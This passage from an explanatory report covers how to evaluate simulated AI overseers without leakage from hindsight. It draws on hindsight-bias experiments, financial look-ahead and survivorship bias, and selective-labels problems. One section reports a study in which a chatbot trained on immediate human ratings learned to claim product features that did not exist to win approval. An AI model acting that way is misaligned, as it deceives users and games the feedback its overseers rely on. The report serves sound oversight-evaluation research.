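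Even so, this experiment has features that most hindsight experiments lack. The students made a yes-or-no decision about a costly precaution, using a detailed file and a stated rule. A laboratory manager deciding whether to insist on payment after delivery has a similar task.

### Asking people to ignore the outcome

Asking the manager to forget about the bankruptcy would be the simplest remedy. Kamin and Rachlinski tested a strong version of this on about half of the students in their trial group. The judge warned these students that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events could have gone differently. The defense attorney also asked them to imagine that the flood had not happened. Of these students, 56.0% held the city liable, compared with 57.7% of those who heard no warning.

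Earlier experiments that Kamin and Rachlinski review had also found little benefit from warnings, appeals to try harder or rewards for unbiased answers. Making people write down reasons why another outcome might have occurred had helped somewhat. In their own experiment, the judge only encouraged the students to imagine alternatives, and they may not have done so.

People can be influenced by an outcome even when they believe it shouldn't count. In Aiyer and colleagues' sample, the 44 people who said that the outcome should not affect their evaluation still rated the successful operation higher (*d* = 0.64). With so few people, the true effect could be anywhere from small to very large.

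*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) reports a more hopeful result. The researchers explained hindsight bias to 90 people, then gave them short scenarios, such as an attempt to weaken a hurricane with a chemical. When the page showed the outcome and people were asked to answer as if they did not know it, they gave that outcome an average probability of 58.9%, compared with 49.8% among people who had not seen it. The first group then answered again on a page that left the outcome out. Their average fell to 49.2%, although they had read the outcome only moments before.

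Salmen and colleagues think that when a form states the outcome, people assume the questioner expects them to use it. If they are right, some hindsight bias comes from the form rather than from memory, and a tester can reduce it by giving the manager the January file without any mention of the bankruptcy. It would be risky to rely on this alone, because months of missing reagent are harder to set aside than one sentence about a hurricane.

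The follow-up two weeks later also suggests that the sequence of questions matters, because people's judgments by then depended mainly on the last answer they had given, whether or not it was biased. If the manager explains in a meeting why the order was a mistake, and a tester then asks her for a foresight answer, she may repeat what she said in the meeting. It is safer to collect her answer before anyone knows the outcome. A validation study can measure the difference by randomly assigning supervisors to answer before or after the outcome is known.

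### What language models do with a disclosed outcome

A simulated overseer's file may also contain the outcome. The developer might try to fix this by telling the model in the prompt to disregard anything that happened after the decision time. This works only if the model can ignore an outcome when told to.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, adapted the hindsight experiment for language models. The main test used 90 everyday situations from a public dataset, each with two possible results. The model estimated the probability of a result under several conditions, each time in a fresh session:

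- It read only the situation (foresight, *F*).
- It learned that the result had happened and had to set this aside and make a prediction "from the situation alone" (*H*).
- It learned the result and got the same question about its earlier prediction, but without the instruction to set the result aside.

The measure of hindsight bias for each situation was the average shift over the two results,

*b* = ½ [(*H*<sub>1</sub> − *F*<sub>1</sub>) + (*H*<sub>2</sub> − *F*<sub>2</sub>)],

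where *H*<sub>1</sub> is the model's estimate for the first result after learning that the first result had happened, and so on. People with hindsight bias would have a positive *b*.

Jhang tested six configurations, meaning combinations of a model and its settings, and entered four of them in the formal test of this measure. All four had a negative *b*, so on average the models moved slightly away from the disclosed result. After allowing for statistical uncertainty, the shift was at least 1.2 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low setting, and 2.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high setting. Jhang had planned to test for a shift toward the result, so the evidence for a shift away from it is descriptive.

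Without the instruction to set the disclosed result aside, Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 points closer to that result, and Gemini Flash's estimates at its high setting were 0.9 points closer. Models may overcorrect when told to ignore something, but Jhang doesn't identify a cause and mentions other possibilities, including noise in the original forecasts and the models' possible exposure to the public dataset during training.

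These effects are small compared with the 33-point difference in the flood experiment, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. When an everyday situation has an obvious likely result, learning the outcome can do little to change anyone's judgment. The models also did not play a particular person or approve anything. Jhang also cites work by Matsuura and colleagues on clinical timelines, in which models did shift in the direction hindsight bias predicts, so the direction may depend on the task.

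The average of *b* can also be zero when the model's individual estimates change a lot, for example when a disclosed outcome raises one by 20 points and lowers another by 20. A simulated overseer has to get individual answers right, so its developer needs to know the typical size of the changes as well as their average direction.

### Ignoring information and not having it

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) describes an experiment on race and gender rather than outcomes, but the same design could be used to study how knowing an outcome changes a judgment. The experiment adapted 65 scenarios from an existing dataset, each requiring a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions that stated the person's race and gender and one that omitted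 them. The last version shows what the model says without that information, a comparison that can't be obtained from a manager who has already heard about a bankruptcy.

They recorded the log-odds of a "yes", which is the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". They then calculated how far each answer was from the answer to the version without race and gender, ignoring the direction. The averages for two models, both older than the ones Jhang tested, were:

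| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| An instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The original plus a version with them removed | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction made the model's answers less like the ones it gave without the information. Asking it to answer as if it didn't know had the largest effect, and that is the most natural instruction to give a simulated overseer that has read something it shouldn't have. If a model would say "yes" with a probability of 50%, raising its log-odds by 1.34 moves that probability to 79%, and raising them by 5.46 moves it to 99.6%.

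The same instructions mostly reduced the average difference in how the models treated different groups. A developer who looked only at that average would have thought the instructions were helping. Jhang's small average shifts could hide something similar, although that experiment used newer models and a different kind of information.

Christian and Mazor's solution, which they call self-blinding, was to let the model ask a fresh copy of itself the question with race and gender removed. If the removal is complete, neither can influence the copy's answer. When told to ignore race and gender, the models consulted a copy on their own in only 24% to 30% of cases, and many of the questions they sent still contained "he" or "she".

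For a simulated overseer, the tester should therefore remove the April email from the file before the model sees it, instead of asking the model to disregard it. Even a passing phrase such as "before all the trouble with this vendor" would reveal the outcome. A fresh copy of the model that hasn't read the email may also still remember outcomes from training.

### The case for hindsight feedback

There is a serious argument that people give better feedback when they know the consequences, although we have so far treated hindsight as a contaminant. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers that get higher ratings. If people rate advice before they know its consequences, they reward advice that sounds good. A model can then raise its ratings by making people too optimistic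 about where its advice will lead.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested this with chatbots that give advice, including one for shoppers. The shopper might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which televisions have it. One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and another from ratings given after the shopper had chosen and a simulation had revealed the consequences, such as whether the television had 8K resolution. Language models played the shoppers during training. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to claim features that the products did not have.

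Next, 200 people each shopped with one of the two chatbots. They rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether the product met their needs. "Utility" was −1 for a product that didn't meet the participant's needs, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. The regret rate reflects how often buyers chose to return their purchase.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
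|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People liked the two chatbots equally well at first, but one of them left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Similarly, if the laboratory's purchasing agent learns from the manager's immediate approvals, it may learn to describe orders in ways that she finds convincing. A simulated overseer that predicts her foresight answers perfectly would approve those orders too, so training the agent against it would have the same flaw.

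How much hindsight helps depends on what the outcome reveals. In the shopping experiment, the outcome revealed a fact that was already true at the time of the purchase and that the chatbot had misrepresented. A vendor's bankruptcy, however, may be partly bad luck. If so, feedback given afterward would teach the agent to avoid a gamble that was reasonable in January, unless the agent also saw many similar orders that went well.

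Baron and Hershey give a related defense of using outcomes. When an evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the decision-maker ignored a warning. Outcomes also help people estimate how often similar decisions go wrong. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticizes courts for not systematically considering whether an outcome is evidence about the quality of a decision. These are good reasons for the manager to review how past orders turned out before she sets next year's policy. They don't help a tester work out what the manager would have said about one order in January, which depends on what she knew then.

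Hindsight answers can therefore be the better training signal but still be wrong for testing a model that is meant to predict people's earlier judgments. In the shopping experiment, customers of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings gave it 3.74 before they knew the outcome and 2.65 afterwards. A model that predicted 2.65 would match their later rating but be more than a point too low for their rating at the time of purchase. If its developer claimed that it predicted the earlier rating, testing it against the later ones would hide the error.

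A laboratory could train a model on the manager's June answers to get fewer bad orders, and then test it against her January answers. The model would lose points for refusing prepayments that she would have approved. The laboratory might be happy with those refusals, but it should then describe the model as a stricter reviewer than the manager, not as a prediction of her answers.

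## What did finance learn from data that contained the future?

To test a model against the manager's January answers, the laboratory also needs the order file as it stood in January. Investors and economists ran into this problem decades ago because they test their ideas on historical records that other people keep extending and correcting.

Backtesting scores a trading rule on past data to see how much it would have earned. A backtest has look-ahead bias when it uses information that nobody had during the period it simulates. *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (Daniel, Sornette and Wohrmann, 2008) gives the example of a test that treats a company's accounts as available the moment its financial year ends.

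Suppose a rule buys shares that are cheap relative to the company's annual profit. On December 31, 1980, a share costs $50 and investors expect a profit of $5 per share, so the price is ten times the expected profit. In March 1981 the company reports a profit of $8 per share for 1980, and the price rises to $80. A backtest that enters the $8 under December 31 calculates a ratio of 6.25, buys the share for $50 and records a gain of 60%. No investor could have known on December 31 that the share was so cheap. The database is accurate, since the company did earn $8 per share in 1980, but the backtest treats the end of the period a figure covers as the date when people learned it.

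### Trading rules tested on the wrong file

Banz and Breen (1986), in *Sample-Dependent Results Using Accounting and Market Data*, checked whether errors like this had affected published research. Earlier studies had found higher returns for shares in small companies and for shares that were cheap relative to earnings. As Anderson and Brooks (2006) explain in *The Long-Term Price-Earnings Ratio*, Banz and Breen built their own database from the 1974–81 tapes of Compustat, a standard source of company accounts. It held point-in-time data, records as they stood on a given date, without later corrections. Small companies still had higher returns in this data, but the advantage of cheap shares was no longer statistically significant.

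The new database also included companies that the standard one had left out after the fact, so the result doesn't measure the effect of misdated accounts alone. It also doesn't show that cheap shares never had an advantage. Anderson and Brooks waited four months after each year of earnings before using the figures, and still found that the cheapest tenth of British companies returned about 6 percentage points a year more than the most expensive tenth. Correct dates removed the effect from one set of data, but a similar effect appeared in another set with a publication lag, so a tester can't know whether a result will survive correct dating without rebuilding the file.

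A list of companies can also leak the future. The S&P 500 is an index of 500 large American companies, and its members change as companies grow and shrink. Most professional databases kept only the current list, so someone running a backtest in December 2006 would probably have used the members at that date. Using correct prices throughout, Daniel and colleagues compared two portfolios that each spread money equally over 500 companies in January 2001 and held them for six years. The companies in the index at the start returned 2.3% a year, and those in it at the end returned 6.4%. Ten portfolios that randomly traded companies from the later list returned about 9.1% a year on average.

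The size of the bias varied over time. Daniel and colleagues repeated the comparison for eight separate decades, using lists of the 500 largest American companies at the start and end of each. The end-of-decade list did better every time, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only three.

Because nobody can be sure of having removed every bias, they suggest running random strategies on the same data and counting only what a real strategy earns above the random ones. A tester could similarly compare the simulated manager with a predictor that approves every order. The comparison would reveal a sample that is almost all approvals, but it wouldn't detect the leak from the April email about the missing reagent, because a predictor that never reads the file can't benefit from that email.

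### When the record of people's opinions changes

The records behind a simulated overseer are mostly judgments, and finance has large databases of judgments too. One of them, I/B/E/S, collects stock analysts' recommendations, such as "buy" or "hold". *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) compared seven copies of this database obtained between 2000 and 2007. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the past records, which should have been identical, differed from one copy to the next. Some recommendations had changed, others had appeared or vanished, and thousands had lost the analyst's name.

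Many of the causes were mundane. Brokerage firms word their recommendations differently, so the database used a table to translate each firm's wording into a five-point scale. If a firm changed its wording and a clerk overwrote the old entry, the firm's earlier recommendations at that level dropped out of the next copy of the database. One firm's 1,716 "market perform" recommendations disappeared this way in September 2001 and returned in November 2002. Most of the recommendations that changed level did so because firms that adopted a new rating scale had asked the database's owner to convert their old ratings to match, so the record no longer showed what investors had read at the time.

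Ljungqvist and colleagues found that these changes were not random, since recommendations far from the consensus were especially likely to change. When they reran three standard analyses on the different copies of the data, the findings generally kept their direction but varied in size. In one copy, the tendency of successful analysts to stay successful was 20.5% stronger than in a corrected version. In another, the average three-day return after an analyst upgraded a share was 2.30%, compared with 3.02% in the corrected version, so bad records can also make an effect look too small.

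A laboratory could easily do the same to its manager's decisions. Suppose she used to answer "yes", "no" or "yes, if we pay on delivery", but new software offers only "approve" and "refuse", so somebody has to convert the old conditional answers. If that person knows which vendors later failed, they may convert the answers about those vendors to "refuse" and the rest to "approve". The manager's foresight answers would then contain information about the outcomes, even though she gave them all before the outcomes were known.

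### Judging the Federal Reserve by what it knew

The closest precedent for evaluating an overseer comes from research on the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States. It steers the federal funds rate, the interest rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula for this rate:

*R* = 1 + 1.5*π* + 0.5*y*.

Here *π* is inflation over the past year, in percent, and *y* is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below its estimated potential. The formula matched the actual rate from 1987 to 1992 surprisingly well, and people began using it to judge whether the Federal Reserve had set the rate correctly.

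Policymakers did not have Taylor's numbers when they made their decisions. The government publishes its first estimate of a quarter's output after the quarter has ended, and then revises it. Orphanides (1997), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2001, went back to the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff had prepared before policy meetings. The bank releases these documents after five years. For each quarter from 1987 to 1992, Orphanides calculated what the formula would have recommended with the figures from that time and with the figures available in late 1994. The averages were:

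| Data used | Inflation | Output gap | Rate from the formula | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available at the time | 3.46% | −1.25% | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| Available in late 1994 | 3.76% | −0.23% | 6.5% | 6.8% |

Measured with the later data, the Federal Reserve seems to have kept close to the formula, about 0.3 percentage points above it, but with the data it had at the time, it was about 1.2 points above. In the most extreme quarter, the formula's results from the two sets of data differed by almost 2 points.

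The revised figures for 1992 put the actual rate below the formula's rate, and some observers attributed the Federal Reserve's apparent leniency to unusual financial strains. But the figures available at the time put the actual rate above the formula's rate throughout the year, so there was no leniency to explain. The recovery looked much weaker in 1992 than it did after several revisions, and the end of the recession in March 1991 did not become official until December 1992.

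A reviewer could misjudge the laboratory manager in the same way. Suppose the laboratory forbids prepayment to any vendor with a credit rating below B. The vendor is rated B in January, but in February the rating agency corrects that rating to C. A reviewer who checks the order against the corrected record will conclude that the manager would have broken the rule by approving it.

Waiting for the figures to settle would not have helped much. Within a year, the formula's recommendation for a given quarter could change by as much as 1.7 points. The standard deviation of the change after a year was 0.67 points, compared with 0.54 for the quarter-to-quarter change in the actual rate. Orphanides and Williams (2002) point out that the "natural" rates of unemployment and interest, which economists use as reference points for policy, remain uncertain even in hindsight. Later data therefore differ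 from what people had at the time, but are not necessarily correct.

Orphanides also used statistical models to estimate how strongly the Federal Reserve responded to inflation and the output gap. Like a simulated overseer, these models predict a decision from the information that the decision-makers supposedly had. In the simplest version, the data as revised by 1994 implied that an extra point of inflation raised the interest rate by 1.57 points, while the data available at the time implied a rise of only 0.79. The model's typical error was also smaller with the revised data, at 0.51 points compared with 0.57, so anyone choosing between the datasets by fit would have picked the one that the policymakers had never seen.

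The revised data also obscured evidence suggesting that the committee was looking ahead. In models that allowed for the Federal Reserve's habit of changing rates gradually, the data available at the time gave a slightly better fit with staff forecasts of later quarters than with estimates for the current quarter. With the revised data, the current quarter gave the best fit. The evidence is thin, because it covers only 24 quarters and the differences are small. Orphanides also notes that the staff's forecasts may not have been the committee's own.

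Further work applied this approach to the high inflation of the 1970s, which some economists had blamed on a weak response by the Federal Reserve. Orphanides (2000) found in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* that following Taylor's formula with data published at the time would have led to roughly the policy the Fed chose. Orphanides (2001) used information from 1966 to 1995 in *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation* and found that the Fed responded strongly to inflation forecasts both before and after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979. The policy may still have been harmful, but the mistake could have been more in the figures and forecasts than in the Fed's reaction to them.

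### An archive of old data

Orphanides had to piece together the old figures for one study. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) describes an archive that lets other researchers skip this work. For the middle of every quarter since November 1965, it stores a vintage, which is a snapshot of the data as they stood at that time. The August 1968 vintage contains figures up to the second quarter of that year, with the values that were in print at the time. The archive is still available as the Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*.

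Finding out when each figure became public took much of the effort. Old publications did not always give the release dates of revised numbers, so Croushore and Stark included only observations they knew were available by the vintage date. They had been collecting data for eight years when they described the project.

Some of the revisions are large. In the 1995 vintage, American business investment grew by 5.7% a year between the end of 1989 and the end of 1994, but the 1999 vintage put the figure at only 2.7%, largely because the government had changed how it adjusted for prices. A record can therefore change a great deal even when nobody has learned anything new about the events.

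Even so, using old vintages doesn't always change the result of a test. Croushore and Stark used a simple model to forecast output growth over the following year, updating it every quarter. Its typical error was 2.38 percentage points with the data available at each date and 2.40 with the 1999 data, although individual forecasts sometimes differed considerably. Croushore and Stark suspect that other kinds of models would be more sensitive. The leak in their test was also mild, because the model received corrected figures for the past but never the growth it had to predict. By contrast, an order file that includes the April email reveals the outcome itself.

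The choice of which figures to count as correct affected the measured error more than the choice of input data did. The same forecasts from old vintages had a typical error of 2.38 points when scored against the 1999 data, 2.67 against figures published a year after the forecast period, and 2.80 against the last figures before a major revision. Replacing the model's inputs with revised data changed the error by at most 0.05 over the whole period, though the differences were around 0.2 when Croushore and Stark calculated errors for separate five-year intervals. For a simulated overseer, the equivalent choice is whether to score against foresight or hindsight answers, and a tester with a perfect archive of inputs can still choose the wrong one.

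### How to date a case file

The laboratory can apply this experience most directly by saving a copy of everything the agent and the manager could see at the time of each query, and never overwriting it. For the reagent order, the copy would include the vendor's record, the purchasing rules in force and the search results the agent had read. If the manager answers, the laboratory should keep her original wording, even if it later converts the answer to a new scale.

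Each item also needs two dates, one for the period it describes and one for when it became available. Suppose that the decision time for the order is January 12:

| Item | What it describes | Available from | In the file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's latest accounts | Year to December 31 | March 20 | No |
| Vendor's previous accounts | The year before | March of last year | Yes |
| Credit rating of B | Early January | January 5 | Yes |
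| Correction of that rating to C | Early January | February 10 | No |
| Laboratory's spending report | December | January 20 | No |

For each fact, a tester should use the latest version available by the decision time. Filtering instead by the period each record describes would let in the vendor's latest accounts, the corrected rating and the December spending report, because all three describe a time before January 12.

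Many existing records do not show when they became available, so the tester has to estimate the date, as Anderson and Brooks did with their four-month gap. If spending reports usually reach the manager three weeks after the end of the month, the tester can assume that every report did. In finance, assuming too long a delay makes a trading rule use old information, which usually lowers its simulated profit. In a test of a simulated overseer, it removes facts that the manager had, so the model may predict her answer wrongly because it lacks them. Where the date is doubtful, the tester can run the case with and without the item and report both scores.

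Calculated values need the same care. Taylor estimated the economy's potential output by fitting a trend to the years 1984 to 1992, so his output gap for 1987 depended on data from later years. The same can happen in an order file. In January, the reagent's price of $700 was 30% below the usual $1,000. If prices then fell and the software recalculates the usual price as the whole year's average of $800, the January file will show a discount of only 12.5%, and an offer that looked suspiciously cheap will look ordinary.

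These precautions are familiar in finance, but researchers still don't apply or report them consistently. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 trading systems based on language models. Only 50 of the studies reported splitting their data chronologically, and 48 reported controls for companies that had disappeared.

### What an archive cannot supply

Stock exchanges record prices whether or not a particular trader wanted to buy, so a tester with the data as it stood at the time can calculate what almost any rule would have earned on any past day. An overseer's answers, however, exist only for the questions somebody asked. At Christiano's example rate of one consultation in a hundred thousand decisions, nearly every decision lacks a foresight answer, and no archive can supply one. If the laboratory shows the manager the January file in June, she will answer already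 knowing about the bankruptcy.

The Federal Reserve is more comparable to a human overseer than the stock market is, because people decide its interest rate. But it had to set a rate every quarter, so Orphanides had no missing decisions to fill in. The staff had also written down their forecasts before each meeting. A laboratory manager, however, may rely on a phone call or a remark in the corridor, so the saved file will contain only part of what she knew.

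Finance also has a check that simulated overseers lack, because a fund that trusted a flawed backtest will notice when its real trades earn less than expected. If a simulated manager approves an order that the real manager would have refused, and the vendor happens to deliver, nobody has any reason to notice the mistake. The laboratory would find out only by asking the real manager about some orders before it knows how they turn out.

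## What happens when only the surviving cases are scored?

A laboratory can save its order files exactly as they stood in January and still test its model on the wrong set of orders. If some orders are missing from the archive and differ from the rest, the score describes only the orders that remain. This error is called survivorship bias, and economists have measured it most thoroughly in mutual funds.

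### Funds that disappear

Investment companies close funds that do badly or merge them into others. Some databases list only the funds that still exist, so the average return leaves out many of the failures. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) covers 2,071 American share funds that operated at some time between 1962 and 1995. By the end of 1995, 725 of them had disappeared, and those funds had earned about 4 percentage points a year less than the survivors.

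Only 3.6% of funds disappeared in an average year, so leaving them out of a one-year sample raised the average return by 0.07 percentage points. In samples longer than 15 years, the bias was about 1 point a year. The bias grows with the length of the sample because funds tend to close after several poor years. A fund that did badly in the last year of the sample may not have closed yet, so its poor return is still in the data. A poor return from ten years earlier has had time to contribute to a closure, which would remove the fund from the data. Old order logs may similarly have lost more cases than recent ones.

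Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, avoided the problem by listing the funds that existed at the end of 1976 and following each one, even through mergers. On a risk-adjusted basis, the surviving funds trailed the market by 0.13% a year and the others trailed it by 2.88%. Counting only survivors raised the average by 0.4 to 1 percentage point a year, depending on the length of the period. Most studies find that the average fund trails the market by about 0.7 points, so a bias of this size can make the average fund appear to beat the market.

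A list can include every case and still lack data on some of them. A later database had "Survivor Bias Free" in its title and listed every fund, but *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 2001) found that it had no monthly returns for 51 of 154 small funds. Apparently, 50 of those 51 had merged or closed. Researchers who used the monthly returns would overstate average performance by about 0.36 percentage points a year, roughly 40% of the ordinary survivorship bias. A laboratory would have the same problem if it listed every request but kept the manager's answers to only some of them.

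### How closures can imitate skill

Survivorship bias can also make lucky funds look skilled. Suppose 100 steady funds return 0% every year, and 100 risky funds either gain or lose 10% each year with equal probability. None of the managers has any skill. If every fund that loses 10% closes at the end of the year, the survivors after two years are the 100 steady funds and about 25 risky ones, which gained 10% in both years. Among the survivors, every fund that won in the first year won again in the second.

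Brown, Goetzmann, Ibbotson and Ross made this argument in 1992 with a more realistic simulation, which *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias* (Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser, 1997) closely repeated. The simulation started with 600 funds of equal skill but different risk and removed the worst 10% each year, leaving 393 after four years. Over 5,000 runs, the better half of the survivors in one year tended to do better in the next year too.

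When Hendricks and colleagues sorted the simulated survivors into eight groups instead of two, the worst group did better the following year than some of the groups above it. A fund that has a very bad year is probably risky, and a risky fund that survives has usually had good years as well. Real funds did not show this pattern, which the researchers took as evidence that real differences in performance last for a while.

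The effect also depends on the rule for closing funds. If the funds in the example close only after losing 10% two years in a row, about 75 of the risky ones survive. All 25 surviving first-year losers gained in the second year, but only half of the 50 first-year winners did, so the losers appear to recover. Carpenter and Lynch (1999), in *Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects in Measures of Performance Persistence*, found false reversals like this in simulations where survival depended on several years of performance. A one-year rule did produce false persistence, but always less than studies of real funds had reported. In Carhart and colleagues' real data, keeping only the survivors made persistence look weaker. Closures can therefore create a false record of skill, but they probably don't explain the persistence in American mutual funds.

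A company could create a spotless record by running many simulated managers and withdrawing each one after its first bad purchase. The remaining managers would have no bad purchases on record, including any that approved risky orders and got lucky.

### When the last entry is missing

Sometimes a case stays in the data but its ending is missing. A stock exchange delists a company's shares (stops trading them) when the company goes bankrupt or no longer meets the exchange's requirements. Shareholders usually lose money, but a database that relies on the exchange's prices may not record the loss. Shumway (1997), in *The Delisting Bias in CRSP Data*, found that a standard American database lacked correct final returns for most shares delisted for negative reasons since 1962. These delistings generally came as a surprise, so earlier prices did not reflect them.

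Shumway and Warther (1999), in *The Delisting Bias in CRSP's Nasdaq Data*, estimated that entering −55% for each missing delisting return would correct the bias. If 95 shares gain 10% and five others lose 55% on delisting, the average return is 6.75%, but a database without the five losses shows 10%. Earlier research had reported that small companies on Nasdaq earned higher returns than large ones, but after the correction, Shumway and Warther found no evidence that they ever had.

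Leaving out delisted companies can make an investment strategy look worse as well as better. Beaver, McNichols and Price (2007), in *Delisting returns and their effect on accounting-based market anomalies*, found that including these companies raised the measured returns of some strategies and lowered those of another. A strategy that bets against weak companies gains when they collapse, so leaving out the collapses understates its returns.

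An order log can also omit the requests involved in an incident. Suppose an agent pays a fraudulent invoice and the laboratory shuts it down within the hour. If the software writes requests to the log only overnight, the log ends with the previous day's routine orders. A tester can cause a similar loss by keeping only orders with six months of delivery records, because this drops every order that an incident interrupted.

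### Requests that leave the log

Funds usually disappear because of their results. A request can disappear from an oversight log because of its result or because of the manager's answer, which is what the simulated overseer has to predict:

| What happens to the request | What the log loses | What the loss depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The manager refuses it | A "no" | Her answer |
| The agent withdraws it when she asks for details | Probably a "no" | The answer the agent expects |
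| She passes it to the finance director | A difficult case | How unsure she is |
| An incident stops the agent | The decision that led to the incident | The outcome |

The problem is clearest with refusals. Suppose agents make 1,000 requests in a year and the manager would refuse 200 of them. The purchasing software turns each approved request into an order and deletes the rest, so the log contains only the 800 approved requests. The laboratory tests two models on this log. The first approves everything, and the second agrees with the manager on 90% of the requests she would approve and 90% of those she would refuse.

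| Model | 800 requests in the log | 200 missing requests | All 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Distinguishes between requests | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Scoring the models on the log ranks the wrong one first. Because the log contains no refusals, the score measures how often a model refuses something the manager would allow, but not how often it allows something she would refuse. The laboratory most needs the overseer to avoid the second kind of error. Collecting another 8,000 approved requests would make the 100% estimate more precise without revealing the problem, and retraining the second model on the log would teach it to approve everything.

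### Outcomes that nobody can observe

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named a closely related problem in machine learning. The paper's main example is bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Only a released defendant can fail to return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) had the same difficulty when they compared an algorithm with judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. If the algorithm would release someone whom the judge jailed, the data do not show whether that person would have committed a crime.

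*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same gap at a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed whether a model was right to reject loans that the human loan officers had approved, but there were no such records for loans the officers had rejected but the model would have approved. Medical researchers have long known a version of this problem as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients get the definitive examination for the disease.

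When a manager refuses an order, the refusal is the label that a simulated overseer needs, and the laboratory only has to record it. The order itself has no outcome, because the vendor never got the chance to deliver. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but are hidden from labels that are undefined after a refusal. Because the manager's decision exists even for refused orders, testing a prediction of it is easier than testing whether an algorithm releases the right defendants.

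The laboratory loses this advantage if it judges the model by how the purchases turned out. One check for leakage compares the model's accuracy on cases where the manager's answer matched the outcome with its accuracy on cases where it didn't. This check also needs an outcome for every case, so in practice it can cover only approved orders.

### Putting limits on what the missing cases could show

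The simplest remedy is for the laboratory to enter every query in a register before anyone decides on it, just as Elton and colleagues listed their funds before following them. This works only if the register includes the answers and any requests that the agent later withdraws.

If a log is already incomplete, the laboratory can still calculate each model's best and worst possible scores, provided it knows how many requests are missing. Suppose 200 are missing, and the laboratory doesn't know how the manager decided them. The model that approves everything is right on 800 requests if she refused all the missing ones and on 1,000 if she approved them all, so its accuracy is between 80% and 100%. The other model's accuracy is between 72% and 92%. These ranges need no assumption about why requests disappeared, but they overlap too much to show which model is better.

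D'Amour explains a similar calculation, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, for comparing a model with loan officers. The width of the range is

*W* = (1 + ℓ) · Pr(officer refuses and model approves),

where ℓ is the cost of refusing a good borrower relative to the cost of lending to a bad one. Suppose 10% of all applicants are people whom the officers refused and the model would approve. If they would all default, the model's cost on these cases is 0.10 higher than the officers'. If they would all repay, it is 0.10ℓ lower. When the two errors cost the same, the range is 0.20 wide. A more lenient model has a wider range, so the data are least informative about the models that most need checking.

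Researchers can narrow such a range by finding out what happened in some of the missing cases. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which studies the average loss in the worst cases, ranks cases by how much uncertainty each new outcome would remove relative to the cost of obtaining it. To choose between two simulated managers, the laboratory would start with missing requests on which they disagree, because if both approve a request, the real manager's answer changes their scores equally.

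That answer may not be available, because the manager may now judge an old request with hindsight, and a colleague could only guess. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses for patients whose recovery nobody could observe, but evaluates these patients separately from those with known outcomes. A laboratory could likewise evaluate cases with a colleague's guesses separately and avoid presenting those guesses as the manager's own answers.

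### Strict and lenient judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between judges to evaluate an algorithm when outcomes are known only for released defendants. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 fail to return to court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 72 fail to return. A tester asks the algorithm to pick the riskiest 100 of the lenient judge's 900 released defendants and counts them as jailed. If 40 of these were among the 90 who failed to return, the algorithm would have released 800 people with 50 failures, compared with the strict judge's 72.

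All the outcomes in this comparison are known, but it assumes that the two judges see similar defendants, for example because the court assigns cases at random. It also cannot show what would have happened to the 100 people whom even the lenient judge jailed, some of whom the algorithm might have released.

This method is less useful for a simulated overseer, because one manager's approval doesn't show what another manager would have said. It might help if other people decide which requests reach the manager. Suppose the laboratory sends requests at random to two assistants, one of whom forwards 95% to the manager and the other 60%. If the model agrees with her on 90% of the requests the first assistant forwards, its accuracy on all the requests that assistant receives is between 85.5% and 90.5%. For the second assistant, the same rate of agreement gives a range of 54% to 94%.

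### Weighting the answers

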